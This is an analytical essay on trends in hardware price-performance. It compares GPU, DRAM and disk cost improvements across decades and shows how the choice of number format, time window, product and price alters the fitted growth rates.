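A standard 32-bit floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. The usual 16-bit format has five exponent bits and ten digit bits. Another 16-bit format, BF16, keeps all eight exponent bits but has only seven digit bits, because AI training usually needs a wide range of sizes more than it needs exact values. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so chips that use 4-bit numbers also store a scale factor for each small block of them.

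Computation is cheaper with shorter numbers because multiplying them takes fewer steps. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes 100 single-digit products, while two five-digit numbers take 25. A circuit that handles half as many digits can therefore be much smaller, and each number takes up less memory and moves in less time. Epoch AI finds that AI chips are on average about 11 times faster with 16-bit numbers on Tensor Cores or similar circuits than with 32-bit numbers on ordinary ones. Most of that gain comes from the specialised circuits, since the shorter format alone would normally only double the speed.

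Dally estimates how much each change contributed between 2012 and 2024, when the peak speed of Nvidia's best GPU rose about 5,000-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions, including Tensor Cores | 12.5 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2 | 8% |

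The factors multiply to 4,800, but some of these gains are worth less to a buyer than to a designer. Larger chips cost more to make, so the buyer pays for their extra speed. Sparsity works only if two of every four numbers are zero, which isn't the case in many workloads.

Shorter formats cannot remain the largest source of progress for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. For this reason Del Sozzo and colleagues reject "Huang's law", the popular name for the rapid growth in GPU speed, after Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang. In one version of the law, speed rises 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year. That figure comes from comparing the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, counting sparsity. Removing a factor of two for sparsity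 and four for the shorter format leaves a gain of about 130-fold, or 84% a year. That is still very fast, but it doesn't account for the B200's higher price.

### The seller's margin

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). This is lower than Epoch AI's 80% for the B200 chip, partly because Nvidia sells most of its chips inside larger systems, on which it probably earns a smaller margin.

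If Nvidia's production costs stayed the same and its margin fell from 75% to 50%, prices would halve and price-performance would double. Even if it sold at cost, price-performance would rise only fourfold, and only once. A change in margin can therefore produce a sharp jump or a slow year, but it can't sustain exponential growth for decades.

A seller's margin can shrink even as buyers pay more, if costs rise faster than prices. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72% in the following quarter. Rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing strategy, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

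### Measured rates from 2006 to 2025

Epoch AI published its study of 470 GPUs in 2022. The researchers merged two earlier datasets of Nvidia, AMD and Intel products, removed duplicates and divided each GPU's 32-bit speed by its price. They dropped models from before 2006, whose listed speeds they could not verify. Their estimates of how long FLOP/s per dollar took to double were:

| GPUs released 2006–2021 | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Yearly growth |
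|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 33% |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 40% |
| Top performers | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 26% |

The "top performers", the GPUs with the highest FLOP/s per dollar in each month, improved significantly more slowly than the full set. GPUs used in machine learning seemed to improve faster, but with only 26 models the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI also suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which would steepen the trend without faster progress in hardware. It therefore preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years for FLOP/s per dollar.

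The study's main weakness for forecasting AI compute is that it measures 32-bit speed on ordinary cores, which misses most of the gains from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats. Epoch AI also checked 16-bit speed for the 91 GPUs with both 16-bit and 32-bit figures, and found a similar doubling time of 2.3 years. But the interval ran from 1.7 to 3.6 years, too wide to rule out a considerably faster trend.

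Del Sozzo and colleagues addressed this in January 2026 with an analysis of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They used Tensor Core speeds as soon as these became available. Their rates, without sparsity, are:

| | Yearly growth, all models | Doubling time, all models | Yearly growth, best model of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years | 69% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years | 58% |
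| 64-bit speed | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 years | 41% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 30% |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years | 9% |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years | 23% |

The two 64-bit rates for all models cover GPUs with few and with many 64-bit cores.

Speed rose much faster than price, so 16-bit speed per nominal dollar grew 41% a year and 32-bit speed per dollar grew 31%. The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these products, large customers negotiate their own, and about a third of the models had no usable price.

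Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed has grown by only 36% a year, and 16-bit speed per dollar by 30%. Its figures cover a wider range of products and treat Tensor Cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Tensor Cores and other cores belong in one series because they compete for space on the same chip. Combining them is the right way to describe what buyers got, but it includes a large one-time gain in the trend. They report that hardware support for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Over 18 years, a tenfold gain is equivalent to about 14% a year, and without it the 62% rate would be closer to 43%. Anyone who extends the 62% rate into the future is implicitly assuming another invention that produces a gain of that size.

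Memory improved more slowly per dollar than processing speed. Bandwidth, the speed at which data move between memory and processor, grew only 8% a year per dollar, and capacity grew 9%. At 8% a year, a doubling takes about nine years, compared with two for 16-bit speed. When a chip spends its time waiting for data, computation on it therefore gets cheaper much more slowly than computation at its peak FLOP/s.

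### Speed adjusted for the number format

Epoch AI's 2026 series tries to keep the benefits of specialised circuits while removing those of shorter numbers. It uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US regulators adopted for their controls on chip exports. TPP is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit ones. In trillions of bit-operations per second, its score is about 15,800 either way:

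989 × 16 ≈ 1,978 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of each quarter's chips by total spending, so each chip counts in proportion to the money buyers spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, 53% of spending went to Nvidia's GB300, which has 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, and 26% went to the GB200, which has 1.76 times. Weighted this way, the average across all chips was 2.3 times the H100's.

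The series' fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval that corresponds to doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI calculated the interval by resampling the data, so it probably doesn't cover errors in the estimated prices. The series uses a single price for most chips over the whole period, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. It also ends before Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which Shilov says brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

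As a longer comparison, Epoch AI sets the GB300 of 2025 against the P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and performs about 200 times as well, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. The doubling time follows from the number of doublings in a factor of 37:

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 doublings, and 9 years / 5.2 ≈ 1.7 years

This is the same doubling time as in the 2023 to 2025 series.

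However, the measure doesn't remove the whole effect of shorter numbers in this case. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. Halving the bits makes it 3.1 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Its TPP is 56,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 at 8 bits, while the P100's is about 300. The ratio is about 184 with 4-bit numbers and 118 with 8-bit ones, so Epoch AI's 200 must be based on the 4-bit speed. If the ratio is 118, performance per dollar rose about 21-fold and doubled every two years. Developers who train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers have seen that slower rate.

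### Cheaper computation and cheaper answers

The price of an answer from an AI model has fallen much faster than the price of computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined language models' scores on several tests with the prices companies charged for using them between April 2024 and October 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year, according to a trend fitted only to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. Growth of 49% a year in hardware price-performance would account for a factor of only about 1.5.

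To isolate the effect of better software, researchers looked at models that anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to offer these models, so profit margins should affect their prices less. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, the researchers found that the price of reaching a given score still fell by a factor of about three a year. They attribute this to algorithmic progress, meaning that newer models need fewer operations to reach the same score. For example, developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, or build a model that uses only part of its network for each word.

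Some of that factor probably comes from software that makes better use of the same chips. Converge Digest reports Nvidia's claim that software updates made its GB200 systems up to five times faster within four months. Such updates lower the price of an answer but leave peak FLOP/s per dollar unchanged, because the chip's specification and price stay the same.

The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. But the cost of running a whole test on the models available at the time stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and worked through more intermediate steps before answering.

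## Disks and processors compared over different periods

Disks improved faster than processors in some periods and more slowly in others. Writers who rank the two often compare a period of fast improvement for one with an average period for the other. The 2005 Scientific American article on Kryder's law is an early example. Its subtitle calls a doubling of processor speed every 18 months "a snail's pace" compared with the growth of disk capacity, but the growth in disk density reported in the article is hardly any faster.

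Scientific American gives disk density as 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956, about 100 million in 1990 and 110 billion in the drives that Seagate began shipping in 2005. Seagate's 44 TB drive of 2026 stores roughly 2.5 trillion bits per square inch, which extends the series to 70 years.

| Years | Gain in density | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1990 | 50,000-fold | 26 months |
| 1990–2005 | 1,100-fold | 18 months |
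| 1956–2005 | about 50-million-fold | 23 months |
| 2005–2026 | 23-fold | 56 months |
| 1956–2026 | about 1.25-billion-fold | 28 months |

Over the 49 years to 2005, disk density doubled every 23 months, about the pace that Moore projected in 1975 for components on a chip. After 1990 it doubled faster, every 18 months, which is exactly the pace described as slow in the article's subtitle. Frey and Sun report growth of up to 100% a year in the 1990s, so density did outpace processors for a few years. The article also mentions a 40-fold gain in four years, or a doubling every nine months, but that figure compares the ordinary disks of 1990 with the density that a university research centre had reached four years later.

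### Fits to one collector's price lists

Buyers pay for capacity rather than density, and most long-run estimates of the price of capacity rely on data compiled by John C. McCallum, a retired professor of computer science. He recorded the lowest prices he could find for disks since 1956 and for memory since 1957, and he listed processors with their speeds and prices. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) fitted exponential curves to these lists. They needed rates of change for computation, memory and storage to estimate when a computer able to simulate a human brain would become affordable. All their prices are in 2007 dollars.

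| Measure | Tenfold time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Disk capacity per dollar, 1980–2005 | 3.5 years | 93% |
| RAM capacity per dollar | 4.8 years | 62% |
| MIPS per dollar | 5.6 years | 51% |
| Linpack FLOP/s per dollar | 7.7 years | 35% |
| RAM access speed | 18.9 years | 13% |
| Disk access speed | 29.3 years | 8% |

Today's RAM is DRAM. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, a rough measure of general processor speed. Linpack is a test in which a computer solves large systems of linear equations, a task that is almost entirely floating-point arithmetic.

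Disks and processors improved at the same rate when compared over mostly the same years. At the rates from the overall fits, a dollar would buy about 14 million times as much storage after 25 years, but only 29,000 times as many MIPS, a difference of nearly 500 times. However, these fits cover different periods. Sandberg and Bostrom started the disk fit in 1980, because growth sped up around then, while the MIPS fit includes earlier decades and a long slow stretch. They also fitted MIPS per dollar over separate 20-year windows. The times for a tenfold improvement clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, and growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s. The 3.5-year figure, which matches the disk rate, comes from the latest windows, which end in the early 2000s and so cover most of the same years as the disk fit.

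The 95% confidence interval for MIPS per dollar runs from 5.3 to 5.9 years, and all three clusters lie outside it. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the interval by bootstrapping, or refitting the line to many random resamples of the same data. This measures how widely the points scatter around a single line, assuming that one line fits the whole period, so it does not account for changes in the trend. For forecasting, they sensibly used the wider range of 3.5 to 8.7 years. At one point they call this range a 95% confidence interval, but it is the spread between the fastest and slowest windows.

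Floating-point speed per dollar took 7.7 years to grow tenfold (interval 6.5 to 9.2), compared with 5.6 years for MIPS per dollar. In the same data, floating-point speed rises roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.89, which by itself would lengthen the tenfold time from 5.6 years to 6.3. Noisier data may account for the rest of the difference.

Disks have improved much less for buyers who need to reach scattered pieces of data quickly. To fetch each piece, a drive has to move its arm and wait for the platter to turn. This process speeds up by 8% a year, which makes it only seven times faster after 25 years. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that updating everything in storage takes longer and longer because capacity grows so much faster than access speed.

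The speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers grew tenfold every 3.7 years from 1993 to 2008, nearly as fast as disk capacity per dollar. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the supercomputer figure does not account for price and each new machine tended to contain more processors than the last. Sandberg and Bostrom had no general list of supercomputer prices, so they could not tell how much of the gain was an improvement in price-performance.

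### Processors decade by decade

Nordhaus's 30 to 35% a year for the twentieth century is an average of very different periods. AI Impacts reports how his rates varied:

- Before 1940, performance per dollar hardly grew and may have fallen.
- From 1940 to 2001, it grew 55% a year, or tenfold in 5.3 years.
- In the 1960s and 1970s, it grew less than 30% a year, so that a tenfold gain took nearly nine years or more.
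- From 1980 to 2001, it grew about 80% a year, or tenfold in 3.9 years.

Forty years without improvement followed by sixty years of improvement at 55% a year would average 30% a year, so the choice between 1900 and 1940 as the starting year is enough to explain the gap between 30% and 55%. Similar arithmetic implies improvement of about 60% a year in the 1940s and 1950s. An analyst in 1980 who extrapolated from the previous twenty years would have expected processors to improve at less than half the yearly rate they then achieved.

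The slow period in the middle is probably real, because it appears in two fairly independent datasets. Nordhaus took much of his data from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts found no sign that McCallum's processor list draws on Moravec directly. Nordhaus has growth recovering from 1980, while Sandberg and Bostrom place the slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s, but overlapping 20-year windows would blur the date of any turning point. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that cheap home computers with weak processors may have lowered the average. That could explain the later part of the slowdown, but it is unlikely to explain the 1960s, when there were almost no home computers.

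Other agreements between studies are weaker evidence. Koh and Magee's collection also relies largely on Moravec for computing speeds, and Muehlhauser and Rieber extended that collection for their 2014 chart. AI Impacts calculates from their data a tenfold improvement about every five years since 1940. This is close to Nordhaus's figure but gives it little independent support, because the two calculations use largely the same machines.

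### The slowdown after 2010

By the time Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote, the trends for different types of hardware had begun to diverge. Besides the bend in the DRAM curve, they found that SRAM progress was slowing and disk prices were flat, while computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. In their data, MIPS per dollar grew about tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014. AI Impacts cautions that this curve seems to fall off sharply in its last few years and appears to cover only CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

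GPUs had by then become the cheapest source of computation, and AI Impacts examined them separately for 2011 to 2017. Its researchers collected 32-bit peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia and found that the best speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26% a year. To see how measured speed had changed, they also recovered old price lists from the website of Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark results. The cheapest entries appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors, so the researchers tracked the 95th percentile of the 50 best GPUs. That percentile doubled every 3.7 years, which is tenfold growth every 12 years.

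AI Impacts' data were poor. Its researchers say they found mistakes mostly by noticing unbelievable results, so the remaining mistakes probably make the results look believable. But Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs broadly supports the findings. The price-performance of its top GPUs took 9.8 years to improve tenfold, just outside AI Impacts' range. Both studies use 32-bit speed and so miss most of the gain from Tensor Cores.

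AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses McCallum's memory prices from 1957 to 2018, converted to 2020 dollars. The price of a gigabyte fell 36% a year over that period, or tenfold every 5.1 years. From 2010 onwards it fell only 15% a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take 14 years. In a second series, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, a tenfold fall takes 5.8 years at the average rate for 1991 to 2019, but would take 18.5 years at the rate since 2010.

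A trend fitted over a long period can hide a slowdown like this almost completely. Using McCallum's memory prices up to about 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years. Adding eleven more years of data raised that figure only to 5.1 years, even though growth was slow in most of the added years.

The chips were at least part of the cause. According to a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, which Muehlhauser and Rieber cite, the capacity of a DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for two decades (59% a year), then doubled every two years from 1998 (41% a year). From 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once (19% a year). Chips with 8 gigabits on a single die appeared in 2014, and quadrupling that capacity takes more than ten years, so growth since then has been below 15% a year.

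The fall in disk prices slowed even more abruptly. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) reports that the price of disk space fell tenfold every 4.6 years between 1985 and 2015, and a chart covering all kinds of storage since 1955 shows the same rate. But disk prices had hardly fallen since 2011, when a gigabyte cost about 3 cents. If nearly all the decline since 1985 took place by 2011, prices fell tenfold about every 4.0 years until then, and the four nearly flat years that followed raised the average to 4.6.

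Muehlhauser and Rieber attribute the flat prices to the floods in Thailand, which destroyed some disk factories in October 2011. AI Impacts sees signs of a longer flattening, and density figures from Fontana and colleagues support that view. They show density growing only 7% a year well after the factories had recovered, even though larger drives kept the average price per gigabyte falling.

Processors overtook disks in rate of improvement in the 2010s because disk prices had almost stopped falling. GPU price-performance improved by 15 to 26% a year by the 32-bit measure, roughly the same rate as DRAM and far slower than that of processors in the 1990s.

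### Curves that bend upwards

The 2014 charts show growth slowing. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute had found the opposite in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They tested six series from Koh and Magee's collection: storage density, communication bandwidth and calculation speed, and a cost-based version of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only products that beat all earlier ones.

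A standard regression assumes that the logarithms follow a straight line and that each point's error is independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. Points close together in time tended to miss the line in the same direction, so they carried less information than the same number of independent points. The researchers allowed for this correlation and replaced the exponential with a more flexible curve:

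y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). If λ is negative, growth speeds up, and the doubling time shrinks by |λ| × ln 2 years each year. For example, with λ = −0.05, a doubling time of 2 years would fall to 1.65 years after 10 years and reach zero after 58 years.

λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected exponential growth at a constant rate. They did not conclude that growth would keep accelerating, because the doubling time would eventually reach zero, which is physically impossible. Two straight lines joined at a breakpoint fitted about as well as the accelerating curve. The competing curves were nearly the same over the period of the data but diverged widely afterward, so a good fit to the past could not show which would forecast best.

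The researchers let an algorithm choose the breakpoints because anyone who fits these curves can, in a warning they quote from the investor Steve Jurvetson, "tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Even so, they expected the two-line model to forecast poorly, because nothing in the model prevents a trend that has changed once from changing again.

Koh and Magee's result also depended on when their data ended. They published the collection in 2006, before disk prices went flat and while improvement in DRAM was only beginning to slow. Muehlhauser and Rieber's disk chart, which draws partly on the same collection but includes a few more years of prices, levels off. Keeping only record-low prices also makes such a change harder to see. When prices rise, the series gains no new points until some product is cheaper than ever before, so a decline in price-performance can appear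 only as a gap in the data.

### How the choice of years changes the rate

The last point in a series has more influence on a fitted line than a point in the middle, because it sits at the end of the lever. Suppose there is one price a year for n years. If the last value moves by δ on the natural logarithmic scale, the fitted slope changes by

6δ / (n(n + 1))

If a product's capacity per dollar grows 18% a year, as DRAM's did after 2010, but its price in the final year is twice what the trend implies, a line fitted to the last five years would show growth of 2.7% a year. A line fitted to ten years would show 13.6%, and one fitted to thirty years 17.5%. The five-year estimate drops sharply even though the cause may be a temporary shortage, while the thirty-year estimate barely changes even if the price increase is permanent.

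Mistakes at the end of a series have the same effect. AI Impacts examined a Wikipedia table of the cheapest ways to buy a billion FLOP/s and found that its 2015 entry was more than ten times cheaper than any price it could find elsewhere. With that entry unchanged, the price fell tenfold every 3.2 years from 1997 onward. Multiplying the 2015 price by ten lengthens this to 3.8 years. Over the table's full 54 years, the same correction lengthens the time for a tenfold fall only from 3.9 to 4.2 years.

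Disk prices in 2026 are high enough to turn a rise in capacity per dollar since 2018 into a decline. In *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, Kretzschmar (2026) reviewed eight years of his own receipts for consumer drives. He paid $18.00 per terabyte in November 2018 and $12.50 in November 2024, when a 20 TB drive cost him $249.99. Two years later, the same shop was selling the same drive for $549.99, or $27.50 per terabyte. Capacity per dollar grew by an average of 6% a year from 2018 to 2024, but over the full period from 2018 to 2026 it shrank by an average of 5% a year. These prices are nominal, but adjusting for inflation of 3% a year would still leave a decline of about 2% a year.

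A change of technology can be a real improvement that happens only once, as the arrival of Tensor Cores was. If a new technology multiplies price-performance by F within a window of n years, it adds (ln F)/n to average yearly growth on the logarithmic scale. A one-time tenfold gain is equivalent to 47% a year over 6 years and 4% a year over 60 years.

Rates fitted over long periods average over many such changes. Nagy and colleagues' storage data run from punched cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and their computing data run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. A rate fitted to either includes the effect of replacing one technology with the next, so it is a reasonable guide to the future only if replacements keep arriving about as often as before. A rate for disks alone rests on a narrower assumption, but it gives no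 information about what might replace them.

Even within one technology, improvement arrives in steps, as makers release new products and customers switch to them. AI Impacts noticed in 2017 that the best GPU speed per dollar had not improved for almost a year, and that pauses like this were normal in its data. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for AI chips show the same thing on a larger scale. Its series for 2023 to 2025 grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and far faster afterwards, so a line fitted to only two of the three years gives a very different rate:

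| Years fitted | Yearly growth | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 19% | 13 years |
| 2024 and 2025 | 83% | 3.8 years |
| All three | 49% | 5.8 years |

So two overlapping windows, a year apart, produce rates that differ almost as much as AI Impacts' figures of four years for the previous quarter of a century and 10 to 16 years for the 2010s. The rates differ because buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024, 20% in the fourth and 79% a year later. Average performance per dollar rose quickly as Blackwell's share grew, but once most buyers had switched, there was little left to gain from switching. Between the last two quarters of 2025, it rose only about 2.5%, or roughly 10% a year.

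Starting and ending a window at the same stage of a product cycle avoids much of this problem. Epoch AI's comparison of the 2016 P100 with the 2025 GB300 roughly does this, since both were new at the time, and it gives the same rate as the three-year series. The agreement makes the rate more credible as an average, although the longer comparison relies on 4-bit speed. Neither window can show how much the next generation will improve price-performance.

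### Rates brought up to 2026

Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends McCallum's lists to the present. It uses his figures until 2024 and, from then on, the lowest Amazon prices each month for new consumer memory and disks. The source changed shortly before memory and disk prices began to climb, so a small jump around mid-2024 could come from the change. Plenty of other evidence supports the large rise since then.

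In a forum thread about the data, *Historical memory prices 1960-2026*, started by vga1, one user read a millionfold fall in DRAM prices off the chart for 1979 to 2009, or tenfold every five years, followed by about one tenfold fall in the 15 years before the recent spike. These rates closely match AI Impacts' rates because most of the prices are the same. Another user compared the lowest price of 2012, $3.70 per gigabyte, with a price of $5.375 in February 2026. The two are about equal after inflation.

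This comparison takes a low point from one year and a high point from another, which makes progress look worse. On the other hand, the most recent DRAM entries were for DDR3, a type of memory from around 2010, and newer types cost more. TechSpot reported that by August 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire estimated that memory prices were back at their 2007 levels. Disks and solid-state drives had both doubled in price by September, according to *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026).

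There is no equally recent figure for AI chips. Epoch AI still listed 49% a year as the current rate in November 2026, but the underlying sales data end in 2025.

The table compares the technologies over roughly matching periods. Each entry gives the yearly growth in capacity or speed per dollar, followed by the time taken to grow tenfold. The DRAM rates for 1979 to 2009 and the disk rates since 2018 are in nominal dollars. The disk rates up to 2015 also appear to be in nominal dollars, except the one for 1980 to 2005.

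| Period | Disks | DRAM | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | 1985–2015: 65%, 4.6 years | 1957–2018: 57%, 5.1 years | 1940–2001: 55%, 5.3 years |
| 1960s and 1970s | no separate rate | no separate rate | under 30%, more than 8.8 years |
| About 1980 to the 2000s | 1980–2005: 93%, 3.5 years | 1979–2009: 58%, 5 years | 80%, 3.9 years (Nordhaus); 93%, 3.5 years (Sandberg and Bostrom) |
| 2010s | 2011–2015: almost no growth | 2010–2018: 18%, 14 years | GPUs at 32 bits, 2011–2017: 15–26%, 10–16 years |
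| Latest years before the price rise | one buyer, 2018–2024: 6%, 38 years | about 2009–2024: 17%, 15 years | AI chips, 2023–2025: 49%, 5.8 years |
| Up to 2026 | one buyer, 2018–2026: −5% | 2012–2026: about zero after inflation | no later figure |

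## Which product and which price the curve follows

Disks sold on the same day can differ in price per byte by more than a typical disk's price per byte changes in several years. To draw a single curve, an analyst has to choose one product for each date and one kind of price for that product. Both choices change the fitted rate, even over the same time window.

### The size with the lowest cost per byte

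Cai's *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* compares the prices of desktop drives at the online shop Newegg in December 2020. The cheapest drives cost about $40 whether they held 250 GB or 1 TB, and a 2 TB drive cost about $50. Nearly all of the price of these drives covers fixed costs such as the motor and case. At the top of the range, an 18 TB drive cost about $645.

| Capacity | Price per terabyte, December 2020 |
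|---|---|
| 500 GB | $80 |
| 1 TB | $40 |
| 2 TB | $25 |
| 8 TB | $19 |
| 14–16 TB, cheapest | $21 |
| 18 TB | $36 |

The 8 TB drive had the lowest cost per byte at that date. Smaller drives cost more per byte because they spread their fixed costs over fewer bytes. The largest drives also cost more per byte, probably because they have more platters and heads, sell in small numbers at first, and attract buyers who will pay extra to save space.

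The sweet spot moves to larger disks over time. Cai remembers it staying at 4 TB for many years before reaching 8 TB. The backup company Backblaze, which buys disks by the thousand, reports in *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* that nearly every new size eventually became cheaper per gigabyte than the size before it.

By 2026 the sweet spot had become hard to locate. *Price per TB* (Betts, 2026) lists Newegg's prices for 5 September. Per terabyte, an 8 TB drive was again the cheapest at $31.25, but a 22 TB drive cost $32.23 and the largest, a 32 TB drive, cost $36.25. The largest drive thus cost 16% more per terabyte than the cheapest, compared with almost 90% more in 2020. When prices per terabyte are this close, a small discount on one model can move the sweet spot from one end of the range to the other.

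In late April, ListOfDisks' *Weekly Storage Price Briefing* (2026) listed 28 TB drives with the lowest median price, $21.43 per terabyte. By mid-July, ListOfDisks' *12TB Lowest Index Median, 28TB Best Listing* (2026) listed 12 TB drives with the lowest median, $35.83. The lowest median had risen 67% in eleven weeks, but the prices of individual products had risen much less. The cheapest new drive that the site highlighted rose 23%, from $18.75 to $23.12 per terabyte. One refurbished 28 TB model rose 20%, from about $540 to $647, though at a different shop. Most of the 67% therefore seems to reflect a change in which drives were on offer. In April the site calculated a median for any size with at least two offers, so one drive selling out could change the result.

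### Moore's cheapest component

Moore described the same kind of sweet spot in 1965, when the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Smaller chips cost more per component because fewer components share the cost of the chip, and larger chips cost more per component because they are more likely to have defects.

A simple model reproduces this minimum. Suppose every chip costs C to make and each added component brings the same small risk of a fatal defect. The share of chips that work is then e^(−n/m), where n is the number of components and m is the average number of components per fatal defect. The cost per component on a working chip is

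C / (n × e^(−n/m))

which is lowest when n = m. If m is 50, a chip with 25 components costs 21% more per component than the best one, and a chip with 100 costs 36% more. At 200 components the cost is five times as high. Halving the defect rate doubles m, which moves the minimum to chips with twice as many components and halves the cost per component there.

Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that in 1962 the cost per component was lowest in chips with about ten components. He had reasoned that because costs rose so steeply beyond that minimum, the most complex chip on sale could never be far past it. The two component counts would therefore grow together, so it was fairly safe to plot the most complex chips instead of the cheapest per component. The same can't be assumed for disks, because the premium on the largest drive can be 90% in one year and 16%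 in another.

Moore's forecast for 1970 also shows that the sweet spot can move to a more expensive product. He expected chips to have 20 times as many components, each at a tenth of the cost, so a chip would cost twice as much to make. A buyer who needs only a little capacity may gain nothing from such progress. In Cai's data, someone with 250 GB of files still had to spend $40 even though the price per terabyte had fallen.

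### Four rates from one price list

An invented example shows how much the choice of product matters. In year 0 a shop sells a 4 TB drive for $100 and an 8 TB drive for $320. In year 4 it sells 4, 8 and 20 TB drives for $80, $140 and $400. Whichever drives are compared, the doubling time of capacity per dollar in years is 4 × ln 2 / ln(gain), where gain is capacity per dollar in year 4 divided by capacity per dollar in year 0.

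| Product followed | GB per dollar, year 0 | GB per dollar, year 4 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drive (8 TB, then 20 TB) | 25 | 50 | 2.00 | 4.0 years |
| Sweet spot (4 TB, then 8 TB) | 40 | 57 | 1.43 | 7.8 years |
| Unchanged 4 TB drive | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 12.4 years |
| Unchanged 8 TB drive | 25 | 57 | 2.29 | 3.4 years |

The 4 TB drive's price per terabyte falls slowly because fixed costs already make up much of its price. The 8 TB drive's falls fastest because the drive starts as the expensive new model and ends as the capacity with the lowest price per terabyte. Tracking an unchanged product can therefore give either the slowest or the fastest rate, depending on the product's age when the data began.

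For most forecasts of storage costs, the sweet spot is the best choice, since someone who needs a lot of capacity can buy several drives of whichever size is cheapest per byte. The largest drive matters more to someone who is short of physical space. Stanford's price series uses each month's lowest price per gigabyte, so it roughly tracks the sweet spot for ordinary consumer drives. Its documentation warns against inferring a capacity trend from the drive sizes in those listings.

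### What Backblaze paid

Backblaze's records are among the best long-running data on actual drive purchases. Between 2009 and November 2022, the company bought 265,332 drives, and its average cost fell from $0.114 to $0.0144 per gigabyte. It moved to larger drives as they became cheaper, from mainly 8 TB models in 2017 to only 16 TB ones in 2022, so its average also stays fairly close to the sweet spot. It avoids shingled drives, a possible source of inconsistency.

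Backblaze describes this as a decrease of 0.52% per month. That figure is the total fall of 87.4% divided by the number of months, about 167. It would be a sensible average if the price fell by the same number of cents every month, but a price on that straight line would reach zero around the end of 2024. The monthly rate that compounds to the actual fall is

1 − (0.0144 / 0.114)^(1/166) ≈ 1.2%

or about 14% a year. Capacity per dollar therefore grew 16% a year and doubled in 4.6 years. Someone who started at $0.114 and compounded the published 0.52% would have expected a price of 4.8 cents in November 2022, more than three times what Backblaze was paying.

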